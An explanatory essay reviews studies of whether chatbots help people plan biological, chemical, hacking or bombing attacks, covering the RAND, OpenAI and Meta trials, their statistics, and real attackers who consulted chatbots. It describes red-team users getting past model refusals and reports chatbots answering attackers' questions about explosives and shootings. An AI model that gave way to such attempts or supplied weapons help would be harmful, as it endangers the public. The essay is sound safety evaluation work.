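*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, a 2023 policy paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, argued that some highly capable models may be too dangerous to release openly, and gave biological weapons as one of the reasons. That autumn the anonymous blogger 1a3orn followed up every citation on biological weapons, asking whether the model can provide something that people can't easily get elsewhere, and whether lacking it is a significant obstacle to making a weapon. According to Matsakis, a number of AI researchers shared the post.

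1a3orn concluded that none of the citations gave good evidence on either question. The best were the statements by Amodei and Anthropic, but nobody outside the company could see the data. The policy paper cited OpenAI's system card as evidence that GPT-4 could re-engineer harmful biochemical compounds, but the card described compounds that were already public. Sandbrink's article reported no experiments and called for some.

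The remaining source was the MIT classroom exercise, which the policy paper cited twice. Sandbrink had also cited it, as had other reports on AI risk. A policymaker who looked at the footnotes would have seen several sources that seemed to agree, but much of their evidence came from the same one-hour exercise with three groups of students.

1a3orn also pointed out that the grant-maker Open Philanthropy had funded much of this work, and suspected that it was paying for studies that could only find a risk. That suspicion about motives is speculation, but the criticism of the design is fair whoever paid for the work. Without a control group, the results look the same whether the chatbots add nothing to a web search or a great deal.

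Some readers objected that the policy paper was about future models and included a footnote making clear that it did not call existing ones too risky. 1a3orn admitted paying too little attention to this, but replied that the paper recommended acting soon based on claims about models that might be far off.

A co-author of the Llama 2 study, who posts as "a g", replied to the criticism by saying that the team had discussed adding a group that used only Google but decided against it. The co-author agreed that, without such a group, the paper does not show that current open models significantly increase the risk from non-experts. In another comment, "a g" wrote that the paper "doesn't really answer the question" of whether those models are worse than internet search.

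The co-author stood by the claim about later models, arguing that language models are useful because they act as cheap experts, so it does not matter that their information is public. As a beginner in a synthetic biology laboratory, the co-author had usually asked senior students which method would show whether an experiment had worked, and had rarely needed to ask how to hold a pipette. A model might now answer the same questions as those students. The co-author also asked sceptics whether they would bet that language models will have almost no effect on ordinary biology research in the next three to ten years and, if not, why weapons work should be different.

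1a3orn answered that most of a beginner's questions are innocent, so closed models will answer them too. If the danger lies in having a patient biology tutor, keeping weights private does little to prevent it. That is a good objection to restricting only open models, but it doesn't show that the tutor is harmless. A trial can measure whether such a tutor gets novices further than a search engine does. Another of the paper's authors, answering a different critic, thought it likely that Llama 2 already helped more than a search engine, but was quite uncertain because of the errors, and hoped the controlled study RAND was then running would help settle the question.

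## 2024: the first trials against an internet-only group

In January 2024 OpenAI and RAND, an American think tank, each published a trial comparing people who had a chatbot and the internet with similar people who had only the internet. The claims made in 2023 had lacked this comparison. Experts scored what the participants wrote, and neither trial found a statistically significant difference between the groups. The trials were too small to establish that the chatbots of the time added nothing to a web search, though some readers concluded this.

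### RAND's planning exercise

RAND published its trial as *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, by Mouton, Lucas and Guest. They recruited 45 researchers, 27 from RAND and 18 from Casagrande's firm, Gryphon Scientific, and divided them into 15 teams of three. Each team played a group of attackers and wrote a plan for a biological attack. The teams had seven weeks, and each member could spend up to 80 hours on the work.

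Twelve of the teams made up the main comparison. RAND suggested that each include a strategist, someone with experience in biology and someone with experience of language models. It wrote four scenarios, with attackers ranging from a doomsday cult to a private military company. For each scenario, one team had only the internet, a second had the internet and a model that RAND calls LLM A, and a third had the internet and LLM B. Both models were available in summer 2023, but RAND withheld their names so that nobody would judge a product by a few examples. No team could use printed material, the dark web or sources in languages other than English, so the internet-only teams had slightly fewer sources than a real attacker would.

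Eight experts scored the plans from 1 to 9. Scores of 1 to 3 counted as "untenable", 4 to 6 as "problematic" and 7 to 9 as "satisfactory". Four biologists judged whether the biology would work, and four security specialists judged whether the attackers could carry out the operation. Since an attack needs both, RAND multiplied the two scores and took the square root to get a "viability" score. This penalises lopsided plans. One team with LLM A scored 4.50 for operations but only 1.25 for biology, so its viability was

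√(4.50 × 1.25) ≈ 2.37

whereas an ordinary average would have been 2.88.

These are the average scores over the four scenarios, with a p-value for each model's difference from the internet-only teams:

| Measure | Internet only | LLM A | LLM B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viability | 3.52 | 3.64 (p = 0.87) | 2.96 (p = 0.25) |
| Biological feasibility | 4.13 | 3.63 (p = 0.68) | 3.13 (p = 0.22) |
| Operational feasibility | 3.06 | 3.94 (p = 0.14) | 2.81 (p = 0.56) |

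A p-value is the probability of seeing a gap at least this large if the model made no difference. Researchers usually call a gap significant when its p-value is below 0.05, and none of these gaps is significant. Together, the eight teams with a model averaged 3.30 for viability, 0.22 points below the internet-only teams (p = 0.64).

None of the plans reached the range that the experts considered satisfactory, including those written by teams of researchers with a model and up to 240 hours of work. This finding doesn't depend on the comparison with the internet-only group.

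The comparison is less informative. The 95% confidence interval from the 12 viability scores runs from about 1.2 points worse with a model to 0.8 points better. Mouton and colleagues wrote that their sample could have detected a change of about 1.0 point, but that is roughly the smallest measured gap that would have been statistically significant. If the models truly added 1.0 point, the measured gap would be too small to reach significance about half the time. The true gain would need to be about 1.4 points for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

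Only four teams used the internet alone, so one team could also shift the result. In the fourth scenario, the internet-only team spent the first page of its plan disputing the scenario's premise. It scored lowest of the four internet-only teams, and both teams with a model beat it. Without that scenario, the LLM A teams go from 0.12 points ahead in viability to 0.25 points behind.

The chat logs and interviews help explain why the models didn't do better. LLM A refused many detailed questions, so its users went back to Google. One team said LLM A "just saves time" and offered nothing beyond the published literature. LLM B answered more readily, but in small pieces that needed checking. The team that used LLM B in the first scenario said it had been getting the information it needed, but it received the lowest viability score of the 12. Users' satisfaction with a chatbot is therefore poor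 evidence of uplift. The Llama 2 study of 2023 had relied partly on such impressions.

RAND also searched the logs for alarming answers and described four of the worst. The models in these cases compared possible agents, outlined how to grow a bacterium, discussed ways to deliver a toxin, and suggested how to evade a city's drone restrictions. The drone advice confused small commercial drones with military ones. Mouton and colleagues judged that all four answers resembled material already online, and they found no answer in the logs that gave a team a meaningful benefit. The teams that received such answers did no better, on average, than teams with only a search engine, although in 2023 transcripts like these would have been taken as evidence of danger.

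### Who was on the team

RAND gave the third scenario to three extra teams, each of which had a language model. Two "crimson" teams had relevant operational experience but little knowledge of biology or language models. The one using LLM A scored 2.12, and the one using LLM B scored 1.25. RAND added a "black" team after noticing that the others were struggling to get useful answers. Its members were very experienced with language models and knew how to get past refusals, but they had no background in biology or operations. They used LLM B and scored 5.24, the highest of all 15 teams.

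The ordinary team with LLM B scored 3.24 in this scenario. Scores for teams with the same model and assignment therefore varied by about four points, from 1.25 to 5.24, whereas having a model was associated with an average change of 0.22 points.

Judging from RAND's logs and interviews, the black team appears to have earned its biology score mainly by diligently reading published research, and it didn't rely on the model for the central tactics of its plan. Its skill with chatbots therefore doesn't seem to explain its success. RAND concluded that a team's make-up mattered more than access to a model. Walsh (2024), who discussed both January trials in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, agreed that this was probably true.

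The black team's score of 5.24 is somewhat inflated, though. The team started and finished late, so only four experts scored its plan, and they skipped the formal discussion that had lowered the other teams' scores by more than 0.50 points on average. A similar reduction would leave the black team at about 4.7, below the best ordinary team, which scored 5.11 with LLM A in an easier scenario, but still more than a point above every other team in the black team's scenario.

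No equally able team attempted the scenario without a model, so the only evidence that the people mattered more than LLM B is RAND's interpretation of the logs. LLM B might have contributed to the "diligent reading", for example by explaining a difficult paper. Still, access to a model did not make up for the crimson teams' lack of background knowledge, at least with these two models.

Differences in ability also make a model's effect harder to detect, especially with so few teams. Mouton and colleagues recommended using more teams next time, with more similar skills, and giving them all the same basic information at the start.

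### OpenAI's trial of GPT-4

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a trial that had more participants but gave them much less time. OpenAI recruited 50 experts with biology doctorates and professional laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. It randomly assigned half of each cohort to use GPT-4 and the internet, and the other half to use only the internet. OpenAI disqualified anyone in the internet-only group who used a chatbot or AI search summaries.

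Participants worked alone on five tasks from Gryphon Scientific, one for each stage of creating a biological threat: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. Each task concerned a different agent and process, so that no participant would learn how to make any one weapon from start to finish. The trial therefore tested how well people could find facts and combine sources more than how well they could plan. Participants had five hours and typically needed about three.

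An expert scored the answers from 1 to 10 without knowing who had used GPT-4, and a second expert checked the scores. Accuracy meant including all the key steps, and completeness meant including the details needed to carry them out. Expert participants who used GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher on accuracy and 0.82 points higher on completeness than those who didn't. For students, the differences were 0.25 and 0.41 points.

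If a participant missed an early step, the later steps in that section earned nothing. Walsh pointed out that someone who made one early mistake and got everything else right could score much like someone who knew nothing. This rule makes sense for a procedure in which each step depends on the one before, but it means a chatbot could raise a score by several points by reminding its user of one early step, or lower it by as much by making an early mistake.

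GPT-4 did not improve innovation scores, which were low in all groups. OpenAI suggested that participants may have stuck to well-known techniques because these were good enough. Participants with GPT-4 didn't find the tasks easier or finish sooner, whereas OpenAI's 2023 testers had done their research faster with it. But a participant who finds an answer quickly can spend the rest of the session improving it. According to Walsh, OpenAI paid experts $100 an hour, which gave them little reason to finish early.

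### Why the experts gained more

Students used the standard GPT-4 of June 2023, which refused some requests, while experts used a research version that answered dangerous questions directly. The experts worked with it in a secure facility, without their phones. Refusals turned up in about 10% of the students' conversations and 1% of the experts' in a search of the logs. OpenAI noticed that students spent considerable time trying to get around the safeguards.

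The experts may have gained more because they asked better questions and caught more of the model's errors, or because their version of the model didn't refuse. The trial can't distinguish between these explanations, because no student had the research version and no expert had the standard one. If refusals held the students back, their gain of 0.25 understates what a student could get from a similar model without safeguards. This matters for older open-weight models because anyone can remove their safeguards.

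The students were also less like ordinary beginners than OpenAI had intended, with a median age of 25 and more education and experience than expected. With GPT-4, they matched the internet-only experts on the magnification and formulation tasks, but OpenAI declined to draw strong conclusions from comparing the two groups.

Participants could ignore GPT-4, and some did, so the trial measured the effect of having access to the model. If the people who never opened it would have benefited from it, the effect of using it is larger than the trial measured. Measuring access is still reasonable, because a real attacker may also distrust a chatbot or forget to ask it.

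### Longer answers

People with GPT-4 wrote longer answers with more relevant details. OpenAI acknowledged that this might explain the gain in completeness. A chatbot lists every detail it can produce, whereas someone searching the web may leave out a detail they found and knew was relevant. The experts' version was especially wordy. In one example it listed 18 items where the standard version listed 10.

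If two people found the same 20 details, but one copied all of them from a chatbot's answer and the other wrote down 12 from memory, the first would get a higher completeness score without knowing any more. This could also affect the accuracy score, which depends on the steps each person writes down, although people are less likely to leave out a key step than a minor detail.

Longer answers still have some value, because someone carrying out a procedure would be better off with all 20 details on paper, provided they were correct. But the experts' version sometimes cited sources that did not exist, so some of its details may also have been wrong, and a rubric that gives points for correct items may not deduct enough for false ones. To find out how much of the gain came only from writing more down, researchers could question participants afterwards or give both groups the same form with a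 space for each detail.

The length of the answers may also have weakened the blinding. Nobody told the graders who had used GPT-4, but after reading many answers they might have learned to recognise a chatbot's long, tidy lists.

### The dispute over significance

OpenAI called its result "at most a mild uplift" that was not statistically significant. Whether it was significant depends on how many hypotheses OpenAI was testing.

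OpenAI compared people with and without GPT-4 on five measures, in five tasks and in two cohorts, which makes 50 comparisons. An ordinary 5% test gives a false alarm 1 time in 20 when there is no real effect. If the model did nothing and the 50 comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92

The Bonferroni correction prevents this by dividing the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. With 50 comparisons, each would need a p-value below 0.001. After a correction of this kind, none of OpenAI's differences was significant. But OpenAI said in a footnote that if it had tested only total accuracy, with no correction, the difference would have been significant.

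An invented example shows how that can happen. Suppose the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread around their average, is 3 points on each task, and GPT-4 adds 0.88 points. With 25 people in each group, the standard error of the gap on one task is 3 × √(2/25) ≈ 0.85. The gap is then about one standard error, but an ordinary one-sided 5% test, which checks only whether the model group did better, requires about 1.7. Averaging each person's five scores partly cancels out good and bad luck. If the five scores are independent, the standard deviation falls to 3/√5 ≈ 1.34, and the same gap of 0.88 is 2.3 standard errors, enough to pass the test. In practice, able people tend to do well on every task, so averaging helps less than this.

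Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, argued in an online essay that OpenAI had used the wrong statistical test. He wrote that the correction for multiple comparisons is meant for "fishing expeditions", in which a researcher without a clear hypothesis tries many comparisons and reports whichever one looks interesting. In his view, OpenAI had an obvious question from the start, whether the model makes people more accurate, and needed only one test to answer it. According to OpenAI's own footnote, the result would pass that test. Marcus did not accuse OpenAI of choosing the wrong test deliberately.

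That is convincing for overall accuracy. OpenAI wrote that such corrections guard against false alarms, while in a safety test missing a danger may be far worse. A correction is still useful for asking which of the five tasks GPT-4 helped with, since that does involve looking for the interesting ones. OpenAI had also listed five measures without naming accuracy as the main one, so a critic could say that the single test looks obvious only once the results are known. Marcus proposed a larger trial of experts with one test registered in advance.

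Some of his other evidence is weaker. He noted that the experts' results favoured GPT-4 in all five tasks, and compared this with getting five tails in five coin tosses, which has a 1 in 32 chance. But the five results are not independent, because the same 50 experts did every task. If the random draw happened to put the abler experts in the GPT-4 group, all five results would lean towards GPT-4.

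Marcus also pointed to the formulation task, in which 4 of the 25 experts with GPT-4 scored at least 8 out of 10, compared with 1 of the 25 without it, and described the GPT-4 group as four times as likely to succeed. If the same five experts would have scored that well with or without GPT-4, random assignment would put at least four of them in the GPT-4 group about 17% of the time. The correction is also meant to guard against picking one striking comparison out of several.

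The total accuracy result is moderate evidence that a GPT-4 without refusals helped experts write somewhat better answers. There is much less reason to think that the standard GPT-4 helped students, and no good basis for saying which task GPT-4 helped with most.

### What 25 people in a group can detect

Even without the correction, OpenAI's trial would miss many real effects. The smallest true difference that a one-sided 5% test detects with 80% power is approximately

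(1.645 + 0.842) × √(2/25) ≈ 0.70 standard deviations

A gap must reach 1.645 standard errors to count as significant. Adding 0.842 gives the true gap needed for the measured gap to reach that threshold in 80% of trials. The square root converts standard errors into standard deviations for two groups of 25.

In the invented example, where the standard deviation is 3 points, 0.70 standard deviations is 2.1 points on a ten-point scale. If a model raised scores on a task by one point, the trial would miss the effect about two times in three. If OpenAI corrected for all 50 comparisons, the 1.645 would become 3.09 and the detectable difference would rise to about 1.1 standard deviations, or 3.3 points.

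The number of participants needed grows with the square of the precision, so detecting an effect half as large (0.35 standard deviations) would take about 100 people per group instead of 25. With experts and students tested separately, that makes about 400 participants. Walsh therefore warned that the score differences in both January trials could have been statistically significant with many more participants.

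OpenAI limited the trial to 100 participants partly because of cost and partly because everyone who takes part learns something about biological threats. Background checks and confidentiality agreements don't prevent this. A larger trial would have more statistical power but would also teach more people this information. OpenAI wanted to be able to repeat the trial for later models and expected other companies to run their own, so it tried to keep the number of people exposed low.

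The two January trials differed in other ways that affect how large a gain they could detect. RAND's teams had weeks to look things up, which gives people using only a search engine time to catch up with those who also have a chatbot. OpenAI's participants had minutes for each task, and its experts had a model that RAND couldn't have used, because outsiders usually get only the public version. Walsh noted that a company has better access to its own models, but readers will suspect a conflict of interest when it tests them.

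### Llama 3 and Claude 3

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), which Meta published with its Llama 3.1 models in July, reports the main trial of an open-weight model from this generation. Two-person teams with low or moderate skill worked through six-hour scenarios about chemical or biological attacks. The control teams had only the internet, and the others also had Llama 3. Meta found "no significant uplift" from the model. The paper also reports a trial on hacking.

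Meta's choice of participants addresses the worry about novices better than OpenAI's did. Most people in the two January trials had relevant training, whereas Meta deliberately included people with little training. The trial also extends the evidence to chemical weapons, for which Danzig thought written instructions were more useful. As before, how reassuring the result is depends on the number of teams and how widely their scores varied.

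A null result also matters more for an open-weight model, because the company can't withdraw the model if a later trial finds uplift. A trial before release can test only the versions that exist at the time, and somebody could later train Llama 3 further on specialist papers, as happened with Llama 2. Hardware limits who can use the largest version, which Meta ran at full precision on 16 high-end Nvidia processors across two machines. Someone without such equipment would have to rent it, or use a compressed or smaller version that may be less capable. Meta acknowledges in its paper that no testing can be certain to find every risk.

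According to Peppin and colleagues, Anthropic reported "minor uplift" for Claude 3, which it released in March 2024. Their review lists the trial as a comparison with internet access, but lists the number and expertise of the participants as "not specified" and the statistical significance as unclear. Without a figure for the uplift, readers can't tell whether Anthropic's "minor" is larger or smaller than OpenAI's "mild". Claude 3 could not search the web by itself, according to Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card*, and neither could the GPT-4 in OpenAI's trial. Any help from Claude 3 therefore came from what it had learned in training or from documents that users gave it.

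### How people read the null results

In January 2024 the US National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which advises Congress, concluded that language models did not significantly increase the risk of someone creating a bioweapon. Peppin and colleagues quote its reason, that the models "do not provide new information" beyond what is on the internet. Even without new information, GPT-4 could have raised the experts' accuracy by bringing known facts together.

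That September, Lentzos, Littlewood and colleagues (2024) took a similar view. They wrote that much, if not all, of the information was available to anyone with "above average search capabilities". Many people don't search that well, and they seem most likely to benefit from a chatbot. Their stronger argument was that living organisms behave unpredictably, so the skill to handle them is a greater barrier than getting materials. The trials of 2024 couldn't test this, because participants only did written tasks.

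Peppin and colleagues reviewed the evidence in December 2024 and concluded that publicly available language models did not meaningfully increase the risk of an attack compared with internet access alone. They described harm from AI in biology as a future risk that it would be irresponsible to dismiss. They also criticised the studies for small samples and poor transparency, and noted that most had involved the same firm, Gryphon Scientific. Gryphon took part in all three comparisons they listed, so a flaw in how it designed tasks or judged answers could affect all three.

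Peppin and colleagues describe every study with an internet comparison as having found a "non-significant increase in risk", but RAND found a small decrease, and the review's table lists the significance of Anthropic's result as unclear. The review also leaves out the Llama 3 trial, which would have supported its conclusion. The models tested were ageing by the time of the review. RAND's were from summer 2023, and OpenAI's GPT-4 dated from that June. Peppin and colleagues mention that OpenAI had since found that its newer model, o1, could help experts with the operational planning for reproducing a known biological threat.

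All these readings are open to the objection that failing to detect an effect doesn't show that there is none. Marcus raised it against OpenAI, and Mouton and colleagues made much the same point about their own trial. They gave three possible reasons for their null result: their participants may have been poor stand-ins for real attackers, the design may have hindered good plans, or planning such an attack may be very hard. Either of the first two could produce a null result even if the models were dangerous. They wrote that their results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk", but they also stated flatly that planning a biological attack was beyond the models of summer 2023.

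The interval around RAND's null result makes it unlikely that the two models added much more than 0.8 points on average for teams like these, under those conditions. If only a gain of three points would be dangerous, this is reassuring about both models as the public could use them, but if half a point would matter, the trial provides little evidence. Nobody had decided beforehand how large a gain would be dangerous, and OpenAI said it did not know how to set such a threshold.

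Averages may also be the wrong measure. Marcus argued that it would be enough for a model to get one malicious expert past the last obstacle. If a model did that for one person in a thousand, the average would barely change, and a trial with 25 people in each group would most likely not include that person.

RAND later published a much less reassuring paper by Brent and McKelvey (2025), *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*. They argue that flawed safety assessments may create a false sense of security, partly because assessors overestimate tacit knowledge as a barrier. They examined models released in 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so their claim can be true even if LLM A and LLM B, from the summer of 2023, were of no use to an attacker.

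## 2024 to 2026: evidence from computer intrusion, chemicals and explosives

Most uplift trials concern biology, where researchers score written answers because they can't let participants carry out their plans. Hacking is easier to test because researchers can check whether a participant gains control of a practice computer. Meta ran a hacking trial with Llama 3 405B, the largest of the open-weight models it released in July 2024. There is much less evidence about chemicals, and most of the evidence about explosives comes from police and prosecutors.

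### Meta's hacking trial

*CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) describes the trial in detail. Of the 141 Meta employees who volunteered, 62 completed it. Half were experts with experience in offensive security (breaking into computers, usually to test their defences). The other 31 counted as novices, but they had technical backgrounds and could all use a Linux terminal, so they knew far more about computers than most people.

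Each participant spent an hour attacking a practice computer, with only a search engine to help. After a short break, they spent another hour on a different computer, with a search engine and an unmoderated version of Llama 3 405B. An attack had four phases: finding out which services the target was running, finding a weakness, using it to get in, and taking full control.

| Group | Phases completed with the model | Average time per phase with the model | p-value |
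|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 22% more (39, up from 32) | 9 min 12 s less | 0.34 |
| Experts | 6% fewer | 1 min 44 s less | 0.75 |

The p-values come from a test of how often and how quickly people finished phases, and neither difference is significant. The time savings cover only people who reached the same phase in both hours. No novice completed all four phases in either hour.

The novices' 22% gain amounts to seven extra phases among 31 people, who could have completed 124 per hour at four phases each. If the phases were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio would run from about 0.8 to 1.8. The phases aren't independent, since nobody can use a weakness they haven't found, so the interval is only a rough guide. But it suggests the trial could easily have missed a gain of a third or a half.

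Wan and colleagues randomised which computer each person attacked first, so any difference in difficulty between the computers should roughly cancel out, but everyone used the model in the second hour. A larger trial with the same design would therefore still mix the model's effect with the effects of order. By the second hour, novices had practised on one target and become familiar with the tools, which may have helped them. Other effects may have held them back. Some sessions ran late, which could have put people with meetings under time pressure, and one participant let the model finish its long answers because they thought the observers wanted the complete text.

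Let m be the effect of the model and o the effect of going second. Meta's comparison measures m + o. If half the participants had used the model first, their hour with the model would have differed from their hour without it by m − o, and averaging the two halves would have given

((m + o) + (m − o)) / 2 = m

Practice could account for all seven extra phases. The model could also have added ten phases while tiredness and time pressure took away three. Swapping the order creates another problem because people who use the model first may remember what they learned from it. Testing each person in only one condition avoids this but requires more participants.

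The experts did slightly worse in their second hour, so going second probably didn't help them much. But professionals have little to learn from an hour on an easy target, so their results don't show how much novices gained from practice.

Wan and colleagues call the uplift "negligible" in the main text, but in the appendix they correctly write that "sound conclusions cannot be drawn" about what caused the novices' gain. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports "insignificant uplift", which could mean that the effect was small or that the trial failed to detect one.

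Participants' opinions of the model were more favourable than the results. Of the 31 novices, 22 thought they had learned faster or more efficiently with it, and novices reported significantly less mental effort. But participants' ratings of the model had almost no correlation with how much faster they worked, a mismatch that RAND's trial also showed. One expert found the model good at evaluating possible next steps but poor at identifying a specific way in. If that is typical, Llama 3 was more useful for planning than for technical details.

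Both targets were easy, and participants had to copy text by hand between the chat window and the terminal. The result therefore doesn't apply to people who have weeks to work on a difficult target, or to systems that attack computers by themselves.

### Chemicals

If Danzig was right that a properly trained person can follow a recipe for a chemical weapon, a chatbot that writes good recipes could be dangerous. But if a good recipe has already been published, the chatbot provides uplift only to people who would fail with the published text and succeed with its help.

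There is little evidence about whether such people exist. GPT-4's outside testers were experts, and in 2023 they described faster access to the existing literature and help with compounds that were already public. Meta's chemical and biological trial of Llama 3 found no significant uplift, but participants only wrote plans.

*A Framework to Evaluate the Risks of LLMs for Assisting CBRN Production* (Stewart, 2024) proposes a way to judge a model's help with making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Stewart, of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, asks whether the model plays a new role or only repackages information that people could find online, and in particular whether it can pass on tacit knowledge. He also asks whether the model can produce relevant output at all, and whether restricting that output would be proportionate, legally required and practical.

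Stewart describes five ways a model might help. One is to outline a production process, listing the steps, materials, equipment and expertise needed. He thought this would add little because the information is probably available in books and on the web. That conclusion is too hasty, because the Livermore experiment showed how long it can take to turn published science into a design.

The second way is technical assistance, which mostly means correcting errors. Stewart's example is someone who asks about flaws in the finish of a metal part. He pointed out that export controls cover technical assistance with weapons, so a company whose chatbot gave it to foreigners might be breaking the law.

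A model might also write code to test a design or simulate a production step. Stewart expected this to be one of the main areas where models could help, but his examples were missiles and nuclear reactors. He thought the models of early 2024 could not help in the last two ways, by designing parts and sending them to be manufactured. For chemicals, his framework therefore suggests that models would help mainly by correcting errors. He offered no measurements, so his framework is more useful for deciding what to test than for estimating the risk.

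### Attackers who consulted a chatbot

On 1 January 2025 Matthew Livelsberger, a US Army Green Beret, blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas. He died, and seven other people had minor injuries. Police said he had asked ChatGPT about explosive targets, ammunition and the legality of fireworks, according to the Associated Press's *Man who exploded Tesla Cybertruck outside Trump hotel used ChatGPT* (2025). Reuters' *Las Vegas Cybertruck suspect used ChatGPT to plan blast, police say* (2025) adds that he tried to work out how much explosive he needed.

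Sheriff Kevin McMahill said it was the first case he knew of in the United States in which someone had used ChatGPT to help build a device, as quoted in MS NOW's *New Year's incidents highlight the rise of AI-enabled terror*. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had given "information already publicly available on the internet" and had warned against harmful or illegal activities, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database. Both statements can be true. ChatGPT may have saved the builder time or helped him understand public information, but he may also have been able to build the device without it.

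The bombing of a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, on 17 May 2025 was far more destructive, killing the bomber, Guy Edward Bartkus, and injuring four other people. The US Department of Justice's *Washington State Man Arrested on Federal Charges Alleging He Provided Material Support* cites records from an AI chat application showing that in January, almost four months before the attack, Bartkus had researched how to make powerful explosions. The announcement doesn't name the application or include a reply from its maker.

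Besides the chatbot, Bartkus had experience, materials and help from another person, so he might well have built the same bomb without it. Los Angeles Times' *Palm Springs accomplice fled to Europe after supplying ingredient for bomb* (2025) cites law enforcement sources who said he was skilled at assembling explosive devices and had built rockets for a long time. Prosecutors accused another man, Daniel Park, of supplying him with large amounts of an explosive precursor. Park allegedly had a recipe similar to the one behind the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing. Relatives told investigators that the two men had been "running experiments" in the garage, according to OPB's *Seattle man charged with supplying explosive chemicals to bomber of Palm Springs* (2025).

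Later cases are similar. In July 2025 authorities said that Michael Gann had built bombs with guidance from AI and taken them to Manhattan. Newser's *With Help of AI, Man Built 7 Bombs in NYC Plot* (2025) also mentions "online guides", and it is hard to tell what the AI and the guides each contributed. Small Wars Journal's *ChatGPT as a Bomb-Making Manual* (2026) covers a car blast at the Red Fort in Delhi that killed 11 people. Indian investigators say in their charge sheet that one of the accused asked ChatGPT how to build explosive rockets and also ran field tests in forests. The attack used a car, not rockets, so even if ChatGPT helped him, it may have contributed nothing to those deaths.

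Some cases don't involve making a weapon. Florida prosecutors believe ChatGPT advised the suspect in a 2025 shooting at Florida State University on his gun, his ammunition, and when and where to find the most victims. OpenAI denied responsibility, according to Associated Press' *What to know about how a suspect in the killing of 2* (2026). After someone left a bomb at a Florida air base in March 2026, prosecutors accused the suspect's sister of using ChatGPT to help him flee. She asked about visas, property and schools in China, according to Tampa Bay 28's *Woman used ChatGPT to help brother flee after IED placed at MacDill*, so it would be misleading to count this as an AI-assisted bombing.

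The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a think tank, has identified at least eleven plots in Europe and North America since the start of 2025 that involved generative AI. ICCT's *Tell me how to make a bomb* (2026) also describes a Cambridge University project's interviews with Boko Haram militants in West Africa. The militants said they used chatbots "a lot", including to make their explosive devices more powerful. Their account is better evidence of uplift than a list of questions, because it describes an improvement. But it relies on their own judgement of what caused the improvement, and users in both RAND's and Meta's trials were poor judges of how much a model had helped them.

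### Use is not uplift

These cases show that attackers use chatbots, but uplift depends on what the same people would have achieved without them. The Justice Department had the same problem in 1997 with the manuals found in bombers' homes. Attackers still learn from other sources. On the day of the Las Vegas explosion, another man drove a truck into a crowd in New Orleans and killed 14 people. Investigators believe he had downloaded bomb-making videos from social media, according to Associated Press' *Missouri man charged after bomb-making tutorials were allegedly used in New Orleans* (2026). The bombs he placed nearby did not go off. If he had asked a chatbot instead, the attack might have been counted as another AI case, whether or not the chatbot's advice was better than the videos.

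As more people use chatbots instead of search engines, more attackers will have chatbot records even if the chatbots give them no advantage. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 people try to build a bomb and 60 of them consult a chatbot. If one in ten succeeds with or without a chatbot, ten will succeed, six of those ten will have chatbot records, and the press could truthfully report six AI-assisted bombings.

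Now suppose the chatbot doubles its users' chance of success to one in five. Twelve of the 60 users and 4 of the 40 others succeed, so 75% of successful bombers have chatbot records, compared with 57% of those who fail (48 of 84). In the first case the share was 60% in both groups. Chatbot use among successful bombers is therefore evidence of uplift only if it is more common than among those who failed. To make that comparison, investigators would need records from people who failed, including those who gave up and were never noticed. Even then, skilled people might be more or less likely to use chatbots, which would distort the comparison.

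Records from a single case can still help. A full search history might show that the attacker had already found the same answer on the web, in which case the chatbot only repeated it. It might instead show days of fruitless searching followed by a useful answer from a chatbot, which would be some evidence of uplift. The chatbot's answers matter as much as the questions, because a wrong answer may have set the attacker back. Investigators could also give the questions to people of similar ability who have only a search engine, and measure how long they take to find equally good answers. That would test whether the information, which OpenAI said was public, was also easy to find. Tests of chatbots often omit this comparison too. Anthropic raised the lack of a comparison with internet searches in a 2026 test by the US Government Accountability Office, and the agency replied that measuring any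 speed advantage was outside its scope, according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026).

Failed earlier attempts would be the most informative evidence. If someone's device failed several times with published instructions, then worked after a chatbot identified the fault and the person changed nothing else, the chatbot probably made the difference, though the person might eventually have found the fault by trial and error. In the Palm Springs case, the two men's garage experiments began after Bartkus's January chat. It would help to know whether the early ones failed, and if they did, whether Bartkus went back to the chatbot, searched the web or asked Park.

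## 2024 and 2025: finding and correcting errors in laboratory protocols

A search engine can return a protocol (the written procedure for an experiment), but it can't work out why one person's attempt failed. A chatbot can at least try, so researchers came to suspect that models could add the most to web search by correcting errors.

Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) cites experts' hypotheses from 2024 about which attackers models would help. The experts expected a model with expert-level scientific knowledge to help mainly groups and highly skilled individuals, but they expected help with laboratory troubleshooting to give novices significant uplift too.

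Secrecy is another reason to suspect that error correction is where models add something. Someone with a secret project mostly can't ask a colleague why an experiment failed, so advice that is always available and comes without questions about the project might be more useful to them than to a student.

### What a good answer adds to a textbook page

Suppose someone making yoghurt at home heats a pot of milk, fills two jars, stirs a spoonful of live yoghurt into each as a starter, and leaves both in a warm oven overnight. In the morning the second jar has set, but the first is still liquid. Her cookbook lists four reasons why yoghurt fails to set: the starter is old, the oven is too cool, the time is too short, or the milk was so hot that it killed the bacteria. The list is correct, and she could have found it online in a minute.

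She describes the evening to a chatbot and mentions that a phone call made her add starter to the second jar half an hour after the first. A good answer would point out that both jars had the same starter and the same oven, and that the jar that failed had been in the oven longer. The remaining difference is that the milk was hotter when she added starter to the first jar. The chatbot could suggest waiting half an hour next time before adding any starter, which would also test the diagnosis.

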